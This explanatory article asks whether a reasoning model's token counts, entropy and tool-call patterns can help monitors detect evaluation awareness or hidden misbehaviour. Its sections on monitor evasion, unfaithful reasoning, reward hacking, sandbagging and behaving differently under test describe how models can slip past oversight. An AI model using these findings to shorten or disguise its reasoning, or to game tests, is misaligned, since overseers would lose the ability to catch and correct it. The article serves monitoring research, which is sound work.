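# A Language Model's Deliberation Effort as a Monitoring Signal

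## What is deliberation effort, and what can a monitor see of it?

Deliberation effort is the amount of computation a language model uses before it answers a question or takes an action. The term applies mainly to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate reasoning before a final answer. The model itself determines how much reasoning it writes for each request, so the amount may be a clue for monitoring. If a model writes four thousand words of reasoning on a request that usually takes it two hundred, something about the request may have triggered the extra reasoning, and the final answer may not mention what it was. AI safety researchers want to know whether a monitor (a person or program that watches a model for bad behaviour) can use such clues, and how far to trust them.

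### How a reasoning model works

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. To write one token, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one using those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A reasoning model writes its response in two stages. It first writes a chain of thought, in which it might restate the problem, try an approach, check the result and start over. It then writes the final answer, with the chain of thought still in its context. The tokens in the chain of thought are called reasoning tokens. Each takes roughly the same amount of computation, so their number is the usual measure of deliberation effort. According to OpenAI, a response may contain from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them.

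Many models also work as agents. Instead of answering, the model writes a tool call, a short structured request to run a command, search the web or edit a file. Outside software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, often with more reasoning before the next call. The whole record of reasoning, calls and results is called a trajectory. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the first request in a run of tool calls usually carries most of the reasoning, later requests that only process a result may have none, and reasoning per request tends to shrink as a conversation grows. A monitor that treated every step without reasoning as suspicious would therefore constantly flag ordinary steps.

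Users can influence how much a model reasons through an effort setting. OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though not every model accepts every level. Anthropic's run from "low" to "max", and Google's *Gemini thinking* lists low, medium and high for Gemini 4. Anthropic calls its setting soft guidance, and all three companies describe models that adjust their reasoning to the difficulty of the request within the chosen level. A prompt's wording also affects the amount of reasoning. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message to get more reasoning from its model, Claude.

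A token count is of little use to a monitor that doesn't know which model produced it, at what effort setting and under what instructions. Records of the setting can be misleading. OpenAI lets developers change the effort in the middle of a conversation, but each response still reports the original setting, so someone reading the logs later would see reasoning length change suddenly for no apparent reason.

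### Hidden states and visible traces

Three hidden states matter here. A model may believe that the stakes are high, such as when a mistake would hurt someone. It may suspect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it is being tested, the test is worthless. Or it may be considering a forbidden act, such as lying to the user or cheating on the task. Here, "belief" and "suspicion" mean only that the network has picked up some information and that this information affects what it does, whether or not the model is conscious.

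The plainest reason to expect a consideration to show up as effort is that a model uses tokens to work through it in its chain of thought. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) add an argument from psychology in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*. People tend to take longer to lie than to tell the truth, perhaps because a liar has to keep the truth in mind and hold it back. The number of reasoning tokens a model writes appears to rise and fall with the time people need for the same problems. By analogy, a model may write more reasoning tokens when it lies, though the analogy could fail. Effort could also fall, since a model that has found a shortcut may have less to work out.

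A monitor might watch three traces of deliberation effort. The first is reasoning length. The second is token entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are about equally likely. The third is the pattern of tool calls, meaning which tools the model uses, in what order, how often it repeats a check, and how much it reasons between calls.

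### Who can see what

The company that runs a model can record everything about it, including its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally on the way to each token. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained network is public, can do the same. Morales and colleagues ran two of their three models, small versions of Gemma and Qwen, this way. Researchers can use activations to train a probe. They collect examples where they know whether a property is present (say, texts that describe a test and texts that don't), and fit a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, to detect that property from the activations.

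Customers mostly reach the strongest models through an API, which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers. As of late 2026, these customers can see much less of a model's deliberation effort.

| | Provider, or anyone running an open-weight model | Customer of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | All of it | A summary at most |
| Reasoning length | Exact | Exact, on the provider's word |
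| Token probabilities | Yes | Mostly no |
| Tool calls | Yes | Yes, where the customer's software runs the tools |
| Time taken | Yes | Yes, mixed with network delay |
| Activations | Yes | No |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google handle reasoning text in nearly the same way. OpenAI withholds the raw chain of thought and sends a summary only to customers who ask for one. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text of Claude's reasoning. A separate model writes the summary, which is off by default on the newer Claude models. Google returns an encrypted record with an optional summary. A monitor can't infer the length of the reasoning from the length of its summary.

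The number of reasoning tokens is easy to get, because providers bill for them and report the count with each response. They can make up most of the bill. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes a response from o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, to a word problem about a ship's speed. Of its 2,950 output tokens, 2,624 were hidden reasoning. The paper is about overcharging, since customers can't check the count, but a safety monitor also depends on the provider reporting it honestly. Wang and colleagues trained models to estimate the hidden length from the question and answer alone. One of their better results was within 33% of the true number in about 64% of cases. That may be accurate enough to catch overcharging, but it is a warning for monitoring, because even models trained for this task often fail to predict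 a normal length closely.

Token probabilities are now largely unavailable to developers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove any request for them unless the effort setting is "none", and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in that guide, does not accept "none". In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why the probabilities had disappeared. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said that the change was intentional and that the Gemini 3 models no longer return them. The usage report that Anthropic describes includes a token count but no probabilities. For these models, then, entropy is in practice a signal that only the provider can use.

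Time is a poor substitute for the count. OpenAI sells faster modes of the same models, so response time can change without any change in effort. Network problems and busy hardware can also affect timing, and Morales and colleagues shuffled the order of their trials partly to keep these from distorting the comparison.

### Why not just read the reasoning?

A monitor should read the chain of thought when it can. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers gave a reasoning model unfinished code and told it to make all the tests pass. They had GPT-4o monitor it for reward hacking, which means obtaining the reward through a loophole instead of doing the intended task. GPT-4o caught far more reward hacking when it could read the reasoning as well as the actions, since the monitored model often wrote "Let's hack" in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought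 monitorability* (2025) also found that reading the reasoning can be much more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. A token count carries a tiny fraction of that information, so the case for using it rests on situations where the text is missing or inadequate.

A model's reasoning text may be hidden, as it is for every customer described above, or unreadable. Some reasoning may not be text at all. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that passes data through the same layers of the network repeatedly, and that part of its reasoning is therefore not in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said that alarm about this was undue and that the company had limited the technique. If such designs spread, token counts will also become a less reliable measure of deliberation, because extra passes through the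 network add deliberation without adding tokens.

A chain of thought can also be unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out something that influenced the answer. Suppose a user mentions that they think the answer is C. The model picks C, and its chain of thought argues for C without mentioning the hint. A monitor that reads this text will find nothing wrong. Training can make this problem worse. When OpenAI penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating, the model cheated somewhat less, but the monitor missed nearly all the cheating that remained.

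According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document published with the model, reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. In its safety overview of the same model, OpenAI acknowledges that models of this class could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. It adds that the evidence comes largely from tests that instruct the model to evade the monitors, and that it has seen no sign of the model hiding a second line of reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

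Morales and colleagues think the length of a chain of thought may reflect how complicated the model's processing was, even if the text played no part in producing the answer. They cite an earlier finding that unfaithful chains of thought were longer than faithful ones. Their view is plausible, but on its own it gives little support for using length as a signal. The Astra system card also gives a reason to doubt that length is harder to fake than content. In one evaluation, just telling the model that a monitor was present could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

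### How to score a detector

Suppose a researcher has nine answers from a model and knows independently that the model suspected a test in four of them. In this invented example, those four answers took 900, 1,400, 2,100 and 3,000 reasoning tokens. The other five, in which the model did not suspect a test, took 400, 700, 1,000, 1,600 and 2,500. The proposed detector flags any answer that took more reasoning tokens than some threshold.

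With the threshold at 1,500 tokens, the detector flags two of the four suspicious answers, a true-positive rate of 50%. It also flags two of the five innocent ones, so the false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases flagged, is 40%. At 800 tokens, it flags all four suspicious answers and three of the five innocent ones. At 2,600, it flags one of the four suspicious answers and no innocent ones. The choice of threshold depends on how bad a miss would be, how bad a false alarm would be, and how rare the real cases are.

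To compare detectors without first picking a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random innocent one. Here, four bad answers and five innocent ones make 20 pairs. The 900-token bad answer is longer than two of the innocent answers, the 1,400-token answer is longer than three, the 2,100-token answer is longer than four, and the 3,000-token answer is longer than all five. The bad answer is therefore longer in 14 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.70. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. A score well below 0.5 means that the bad cases tend to be shorter, and if this is known in advance, a monitor can flag short answers instead. Detection is harder when a state lengthens reasoning on some tasks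 and shortens it on others, because the two effects can cancel, giving an AUROC of 0.5 and no useful threshold.

Among the same nine answers, the suspicious ones average 1,850 tokens and the innocent ones 1,240. This 49% gap makes the signal look stronger than it is, because a detector based on token count has to flag two in five innocent answers to catch half of the suspicious ones.

Collecting more answers makes the estimate of each group's average more precise, but it doesn't reduce the overlap between the two groups. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are *d* standard deviations apart, the AUROC is Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For *d* = 0.2, the AUROC is 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. But with 4,000 independent answers in each group, the same gap would be about nine standard errors from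 zero, which would be strong evidence that the averages differ. An AUROC of 0.95 needs a gap of about 2.3 standard deviations, regardless of sample size.

Another advantage of experiments over monitoring is that they can compare many answers to the same question. Morales and colleagues gave each model the same 210 questions under three different instructions, up to twenty times, and their statistics account for some questions taking longer than others under any instruction. A monitor in use sees only one answer to one question, and usually has no matching answer from a model operating normally for comparison. Morales and colleagues describe their result as a difference between groups and leave the detection of single cases to future work.

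## What ordinarily makes a model think longer?

A monitor can judge whether 3,000 reasoning tokens is suspicious only with a rough estimate of how many the request would normally take. Difficulty is the best-studied influence on reasoning length. The surrounding text, the provider's settings and chance also matter, and any of these can change the length by a factor of two or more.

### How models came to set their own effort

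A conventional neural network does the same amount of computation for every input, easy or hard. In 2016 Alex Graves of Google DeepMind proposed an alternative called adaptive computation time. He worked with recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. His network could process each item several times. After each pass it produced a number between 0 and 1, and it moved to the next item once these numbers added up to nearly 1. Graves added a small penalty for every extra pass during training, so the network learned to use more passes mainly where they reduced its errors.

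Later work used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, an agent on its way to a goal could move immediately or first run a "rollout", an imagined sequence of moves. The researchers counted rollouts as the agent's thinking time and compared them with the time people took in the same positions.

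A reasoning model stops reasoning when it writes an end-of-reasoning token, which it generates like any other token. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, OpenAI had used reinforcement learning by the end of 2024 to train its o1 models to write long chains of thought. The training rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. If longer reasoning produces more correct answers, it becomes more common, even when nobody rewards length itself.

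*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) measured how long the open model Olmo 3 reasoned on a standard set of mathematics problems after successive stages of training. The version trained only to imitate worked examples averaged 2,671 reasoning tokens. Training on preferences between answers raised the average to 3,051, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 3,664. Length rose by 37%, while accuracy rose from 94.5% to 95.2%. A monitor calibrated on one version of a model could therefore be badly wrong about the next.

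### When is another step worth its cost?

According to resource rationality, a theory from psychology, a sensible thinker should keep thinking as long as the expected improvement in the answer is worth more than the effort. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth et al., 2026) uses this theory to judge how efficiently models reason. A simple version of the theory is enough to derive its predictions.

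Suppose a model that answers at once has a chance *e* of being wrong, and each step of reasoning removes a share *r* of whatever chance of error remains. A correct answer is worth *V* and a step costs *c*. Step number *n* then adds

*V* × *e* × *r* × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − 1)

to the expected value of the answer, and the model should take the step if this is more than *c*. Each step gains less than the one before, so the model can stop at the first step that isn't worth taking.

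The table shows how much reasoning a model should do on three invented problems. The model starts with a 50% chance of error, and each 500-token step of reasoning carries a penalty of 5.

| Share of remaining error that each step removes | Correct answer worth 100 | Correct answer worth 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (easy) | 3 steps, 1,500 tokens | 4 steps, 2,000 tokens |
| 25% (hard) | 4 steps, 2,000 tokens | 6 steps, 3,000 tokens |
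| 8% (very hard) | 0 steps | 6 steps, 3,000 tokens |

In the first row, the three steps add 25, 12.5 and 6.25 to the value of the answer. A fourth would add 3.1, which is not enough to justify taking it. It makes sense to reason longer about harder problems, but only up to a point, after which it is better to guess or give up. A very short chain of thought can therefore mean that a problem is trivial or that it is hopeless.

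Higher stakes also justify more reasoning, but the amount grows slowly. On the easy problem in the first row, each doubling of the stakes adds one step, so an answer worth a thousand times as much justifies thirteen steps instead of three. The effect also depends on difficulty, since the same doubling adds six steps in the last row. So even for a perfectly rational model, no fixed number of extra tokens would indicate high stakes.

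Training may not teach a model to adjust its effort to the stakes. If every correct answer earns the same reward, *V* never changes, so the model gets practice in adjusting to difficulty but not to stakes. It might still learn from human writing to take more care when a lot depends on the answer. The theory therefore gives more reason to expect an effect of difficulty than an effect of stakes.

### Harder problems take longer, for people and for models

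The best-known evidence on difficulty comes from a 2025 study by Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, they gave people and reasoning models the same problems, of seven types, then timed the people and counted the models' tokens. Both groups spent the least effort on arithmetic and the most on puzzles that require inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids.

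*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports the main correlations for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Across the seven types of problem, average token counts and average human times correlated at 0.97. Among problems of the same type, the correlation averaged 0.57. The lower figure matters more to a monitor, which often has to compare similar requests. It suggests that, within a type, token counts and human times share only about a third of their variation (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

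Critics raised two objections in the same journal. Vankov and colleagues pointed out that models write at length even about "2 + 2", and argued that length may be a stylistic habit learned in training. Others objected that two systems can show matching totals without working in the same way. The second objection is serious for psychology but matters little for monitoring, which depends on length being predictable from difficulty, not on models thinking like people. The first is harder to reconcile with Hu and Wang's results. Hu and Wang compared arithmetic problems that differed in one respect, such as whether the sum involved carrying or had a third number to add. The harder version took more tokens in 47 of 48 comparisons, which a general habit of wordiness would not explain.

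Question length can also produce a correlation of this kind, because long questions take people longer to read and may lead models to write more. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, corrected for this. In the study, 120 people and seven reasoning models read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. There were 160 such items. Question length correlated with human response time at 0.67. After Arthur removed the part of both measures that question length predicts, the remaining correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, reached 0.20 when told to think step by step, and its gap from DeepSeek-R1 (0.33) was small enough to be due to chance.

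Arthur also ran three of the models many times on each item and averaged the token counts. For the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight GPT-OSS models, averaging 25 runs raised the correlation from 0.41 to 0.55, so the single-run correlations are weak partly because of noise.

Models also reason longer about harder cases when the material is something a safety monitor might care about. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Predicts Human Decision Time in Content Moderation*, found that reasoning length in three leading models predicted how long people took to make the same moderation decisions. Both people and models took longer when important features of the cases were held constant, presumably because the cases were then harder to tell apart. A model may therefore reason at length about an offensive post only because the decision is difficult.

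### Reasoning that gains nothing

Resource rationality predicts that a model will stop reasoning about an unanswerable question once it detects that essential information is missing, because more reasoning would not help. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this prediction on models from six families. Some of their questions were school mathematics problems from which a benchmark's designers had deleted one number, and others rested on a false premise or asked about something unknown. They told the models that information might be missing and, if so, to stop reasoning as soon as possible.

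The models wrote at least as much on the unanswerable questions as on the answerable ones. The evidence that they wrote more is weaker, and the researchers put the probability at 85%. Yet the models had identified the missing information within about the first quarter of the chain of thought. A monitor that flagged unusually long reasoning could therefore flag a user who forgot to include a number.

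When the researchers trained several small models with a reward that penalised reasoning past that point, the chains of thought became 44% shorter on average and the models recognised unanswerable questions more often. The waste therefore comes from training, and a developer can remove it.

The study also tested people, recruiting 126 through an online platform and analysing the 83 who passed an attention check. They took about as long over unanswerable questions as over answerable ones. Some questions were worth more points, which counted towards a bonus of up to £0.20. People took about 13% longer on these high-value questions than on questions presented without any mention of points, though the plausible range is wide, from 1% to 26%. Some of the extra time may have gone on reading the message about the points. Still, the theory would predict a small increase for such a small prize.

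Irrelevant text can have a much larger effect. Rodionov and colleagues gave five models the same problems alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, as the second turn of a conversation about unrelated problems, or paired with another problem in one message. On olympiad mathematics, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 28,771 reasoning tokens on problems given alone and 16,415 when Shakespeare came first. The largest reduction was 74%, for Gemini 3 Flash on science questions in the second turn of a conversation. A model wrote more than it had on the problem alone in only one case, and the increase was under 3%.

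The models still took nearly as long to reach a first answer. When Shakespeare text came before the problem, Qwen3-32B's reasoning up to its first answer shrank by 12%, while the later reasoning, which is mostly checking, shrank by 36%. The researchers then took nearly finished chains of thought, deleted the last 64 tokens and let the model continue them with different text in front of the problem. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no extra text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" also became rarer with the irrelevant text. The chains of thought contained no sign of confusion, only an occasional brief remark that the extra text was irrelevant.

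This makes it harder to detect evaluation awareness by comparing how long a model reasons in tests and in real use. Many test questions are short and stand alone, while a deployed agent may have thousands of tokens of files and earlier messages in its context. A model would therefore tend to reason longer on the tests even without evaluation awareness.

Models also misjudge how much to reason when one message contains several tasks. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test of ten models, based on the principle that two problems together should take as much reasoning as the two apart. Most of the models reasoned longer on harder tasks, but none followed this principle on combined tasks. The way a choice is presented also matters. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when a choice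 came with a preselected default.

### Requested effort and actual effort

A monitor might hope to correct for the effort setting by reading it from the request. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, shows why that can fail. Kraishan sent 30 short decision problems to four reasoning models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, and asked for different limits on reasoning. The models used these average numbers of reasoning tokens:

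| Model | Limit of 0 | Limit of 1,024 | Limit of 4,096 | Limit of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,188 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (reasoning version) | 1,074 | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within every limit and never came near the larger ones. OpenAI's models accept only an effort level, so OpenRouter converts the numeric limit into an effort level, and GPT-5.1 reasoned the same amount under all three positive limits. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even when the limit was zero. When the limit was 1,024, DeepSeek-R1 exceeded it in 79% of its responses.

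Hu and Wang found that the effort setting of the two GPT-OSS models had almost no effect on how much they wrote on arithmetic problems and only a modest effect on longer problems. They conclude that the setting works as a ceiling, and that training fixes how the model divides its effort among problems. That fits Claude's row in the table, but it doesn't hold for every model. In *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, moving GPT-5 from minimal to low effort raised the cost of reasoning nearly thirtyfold in one set of tasks, and moving it to medium raised it about a hundredfold. The size of the correction therefore has to be measured for each model and kind of work.

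The provider's software can change the token count without any change in the model. *Exstill* notes that GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending partly on how complex the request looks. A sudden jump in length might reflect a switch between models. Operators also set a hard cap on output, and the software cuts the model off at that limit. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran Qwen3-8B with a cap of 256 tokens. Every response hit the cap before the model had written any answer, so the average reasoning length was exactly 256 tokens.

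### The same question, asked again

Even with all of this held fixed, the amount a model writes varies from run to run. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three models six times on each of 60 competition mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the token count for a given problem averaged 29% of the mean. The longest run was typically 2.6 times as long as the shortest, and at most 9.7 times.

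This variation limits any detector based on length. Suppose a monitor knows the exact average length for each request, and lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 29% of that average. If a hidden state made the model write 13% more, the increase that people showed for high-value questions, the AUROC would be about 0.62. An increase of 29% would give 0.76, and reaching 0.95 would take an increase of about two thirds.

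In practice, a monitor doesn't have the average reasoning length for each request. Chen and colleagues tried to predict the cost of single requests, which comes largely from reasoning tokens. Using prompt length reduced the average error by only 1% compared with always guessing each model's mean. Using the five most similar past requests cut the error by 23%, though for Gemini 3.1 Pro even this explained almost none of the variation. It is also hard to use one model's reasoning length as a baseline for another's. On one probability problem that both solved, GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749.

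### What a monitor has to correct for

Before it treats long reasoning as a sign of anything hidden, a monitor has to deal with at least these ordinary causes:

- **The model and its version.** Each needs its own baseline, and the provider has to record which model handled the request.
- **Effort settings and output caps.** The monitor needs measured token counts at each setting, and a record of whether the model stopped by itself or hit the cap.
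- **Difficulty.** Similar past requests give a rough estimate, and close judgement calls count as difficult.
- **Missing information.** Vague or impossible requests need a baseline of their own.
- **Length and wording of the prompt.** Arthur's method of removing the part that prompt length predicts works here too.
- **Surrounding text.** A request late in a long conversation is comparable only with others in a similar position.
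- **Several tasks in one message.** Adding up the usual lengths will give the wrong expectation.
- **Chance.** Averaging nine runs of a request would cut the random variation from 29% to about 10%.

The last correction can fail when something in the request makes the model suspect a test. The same thing will probably happen on every run, so the average will include the extra reasoning that the monitor is meant to detect. The reruns have to be compared with an equally difficult version of the request that lacks the trigger, and the monitor's designers can write that version only if they already have a guess about what the trigger is.

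## How can anyone tell that a model suspects a test?

To find out whether long reasoning is a sign that a model suspects a test, researchers need to know which answers the model gave while it suspected one, and they need evidence other than length to tell. The nine invented answers used earlier to explain AUROC were already labeled. Researchers label real answers by asking the model, reading its chain of thought for remarks about tests, reading its activations, or training it beforehand to reveal when it suspects a test. Each of these methods mislabels some answers.

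If the mistakes have nothing to do with length, their effect is easy to work out. Suppose a share *a* of the answers labelled suspicious really are suspicious, and so is a share *b* of the answers labelled innocent. Then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (*a* − *b*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With *a* at 80% and *b* at 30%, a detector whose true AUROC is 0.80 appears to score 0.65. Bad labels can therefore hide a working signal. If the labeling mistakes depend on how much the model wrote, they can also make a useless signal appear to work.

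### Asking the model

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests and which from real use. The best model's overall AUROC was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. On transcripts of agents doing tasks, the best score was 0.95, probably because file names and system settings often reveal a test.

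In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this benchmark with 746 transcripts after finding two faults in the method. Needham and colleagues had chosen five questions that worked well and cost little to run on GPT-4.1, then used the same five for every model. Li and colleagues wrote a pool of 20 questions. For each model, they tried every combination of up to five questions on a fifth of the transcripts and kept the one that best separated tests from real use. A model's score for a transcript is the share of the chosen questions that the model answers with "test". The fixed set had understated some models' AUROC by as much as 0.08.

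The other fault was in the real-use transcripts. Differences between the models that wrote the assistant's side explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, and every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. Writing style was therefore affecting scores that should have depended only on where a conversation came from. The effect remained even after the judge rewrote up to nine of the latest messages. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the judge's own model family. When those are missing, they standardise the scores within each group of transcripts and move each score a tenth of the way towards its standardised value.

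Before that correction, AUROC across 12 models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest. Companies have since released stronger models, which probably score higher.

The answers also depend on the exact question. GPT-5.4 classified transcripts from two benchmarks built from realistic work, one in coding and one in professional tasks. It chose "test" at most 5% of the time when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but more than 89% of the time when asked where the same interaction came from. Both answers are defensible, since a benchmark item can also be a sensible piece of work, so "does the model suspect a test?" has no single answer for these tasks.

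Asking a model whether it is being tested may also put that idea into its context. Li and colleagues use AUROC partly because it depends only on how the scores rank, so a question that raised every score equally would not change it. They concede that the question might raise scores more for ambiguous conversations than for clear ones, which would bias the result. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which they did not test.

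The method has a more basic limitation for studies of reasoning length, because the model is asked whether a finished transcript comes from a test. A high score shows that the model could have recognised the test, but not that it did so while working on the task. Li and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound. Researchers can use the method to find out which tasks look like tests to the model, but not whether the model suspected a test when it gave a particular answer.

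### Reading the model's remarks

Verbalised evaluation awareness is tied to a particular answer. Usually a second language model searches the chain of thought for remarks such as a suggestion that the user may be checking whether the model will refuse. How often it finds them varies widely. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, which found such remarks in up to a third of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs in one set of tests. They also cite Anthropic's report that the rate rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Open-weight models can make such remarks much less often. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had GPT-5.4 grade 3,000 outputs from each of six such models on an honesty benchmark. At least 93.9% of every model's outputs showed no sign of awareness, although the grader was instructed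 to pick the lower score when in doubt.

Remarks about being tested are an awkward label for suspicion in studies of length, because a longer chain of thought has more room for one. If a model had a 5% chance of making such a remark in every 1,000 tokens, whether or not it suspected a test, a chain of 1,000 tokens would contain a remark 5% of the time, and a chain of 10,000 tokens about 40% of the time. Length would then predict remarks well without providing any evidence of suspicion.

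It is also unclear whether a remark about being tested has much effect on what the model does next. One team tested this by editing the reasoning of eight open-weight models on questions about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics. They inserted a sentence about being evaluated into chains of thought that had none, then let the model continue. The control was a sentence about the model's own thinking that didn't mention evaluation. When inserted a third of the way into the reasoning, the sentence about evaluation made almost no difference to the answers. It had more effect at the very start, where it moved political answers towards taking no side by 11 percentage points.

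The team also removed remarks about tests from chains of thought. They cut each chain just before the first such remark and had the model continue until it produced a version without one. Most models needed several attempts, and the team often reached its limit of 20 because the model kept making such remarks. When a version without them did appear, the answers had changed only slightly.

The results fit two explanations. The model may settle on an answer early, so that a later remark about being tested doesn't affect it. Or the suspicion may persist after the remark is deleted and keep affecting the answer without being stated. The remarks kept returning after deletion, which makes this second explanation more plausible. The averages also hide some large effects in individual models. GPT-OSS-120B's political answers moved 26 points to the left, while other models became less committal. And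 the models seldom misbehaved on the safety and alignment questions to begin with, so awareness of a test could do little to improve their behavior.

*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that models can behave differently in a test without mentioning the test in their reasoning. The post deserves some caution, since LessWrong automatically rejected it under the forum's rule against text written with a language model's help. Its author added a note to prompts announcing an evaluation that safety researchers would review. Claude Opus 4.7 became 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse them. On the prompts behind this comparison, neither model's reasoning mentioned the evaluation. In two later samples with a broader mix of prompts, both models shifted in the same directions as before, but only by 5 to 7 points.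 The author had first attributed a shift in Qwen3's refusals to its remarks about being tested, but that finding failed to replicate on new prompts.

In the post's main result, which doesn't involve an added note, six models refused between 7.5 and 13 percentage points more often on prompts that people had labelled as tests than on prompts labelled as real use. The difference was statistically significant for five of them. The author concludes that the prompt predicts a change in refusals better than the reasoning does. That may be so, but the result is weak evidence that the models suspected a test, because test prompts include safety tests, which probably contain more requests that a model would refuse from anybody. The experiment with the added note is better evidence because the underlying requests stayed the same. A researcher who labelled answers by whether they mentioned a test would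 have labelled the changed refusals in that experiment "no suspicion".

The post also warns against concluding that remarks never matter. It cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which, after training meant to prevent scheming, a model's reasoning about evaluation affected whether it took covert actions.

### Reading the model's activations

A probe might catch suspicion that a model never writes down. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built one for Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Their most useful training set consisted of about 200 questions such as whether the model was aware of undergoing an evaluation. Each appeared twice, once with the answer that meant "test" and once with the opposite answer. They averaged the activations in each group at a given layer of the network and took the difference:

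*v* = (average activation, "test") − (average activation, "not a test")

To score a new prompt, they took the dot product of each token's activation with *v* and averaged the results. A higher score means the activations lie further towards the "test" side.

Nguyen and colleagues tried the probe on 400 prompts from a public benchmark and got an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for prompt length. They then ran the probe on prompts from four sets of deception tests. It classified all the prompts in an insider-trading scenario as tests, along with 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, 81% of a role-playing set and 37% of a set called AI Liar. They took this as a sign that many safety tests already look artificial to the model.

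If *v* captured what the model uses to recognise a test, then adding or subtracting it during a run (steering) should change the model's behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while telling the model in the prompt that it was in deployment recovered 83%. They also steered with features that another tool had extracted from the network's activations. The best of these recovered 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered 22%, so it is hard to attribute the improvement to anything about tests.

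Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, had more success with steering. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether they named a realistic website or an obviously fake one. A second model marked passages where the reasoning mentioned a test, and the researchers trained probes to tell the activations behind those passages from the activations behind ordinary ones. The probes were right 93% to 95% of the time. They then edited the reasoning models' weights along the probe's direction. In QwQ-32B, one of three reasoning models, 18% of responses mentioned a test before editing. Editing in one direction lowered that share to under 1%, and editing in the other raised it to 58%.

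Steering also affected compliance, but the direction varied by model. Steering Qwen3 away from test awareness doubled the rate at which it carried out harmful tasks with realistic details. In some other models, steering towards awareness raised that rate. So whatever the probe found does affect behaviour. But the probe's training labels came from remarks, so its high accuracy shows that it can recognise reasoning about tests. It doesn't show whether the probe would detect suspicion in a model that wrote nothing about it.

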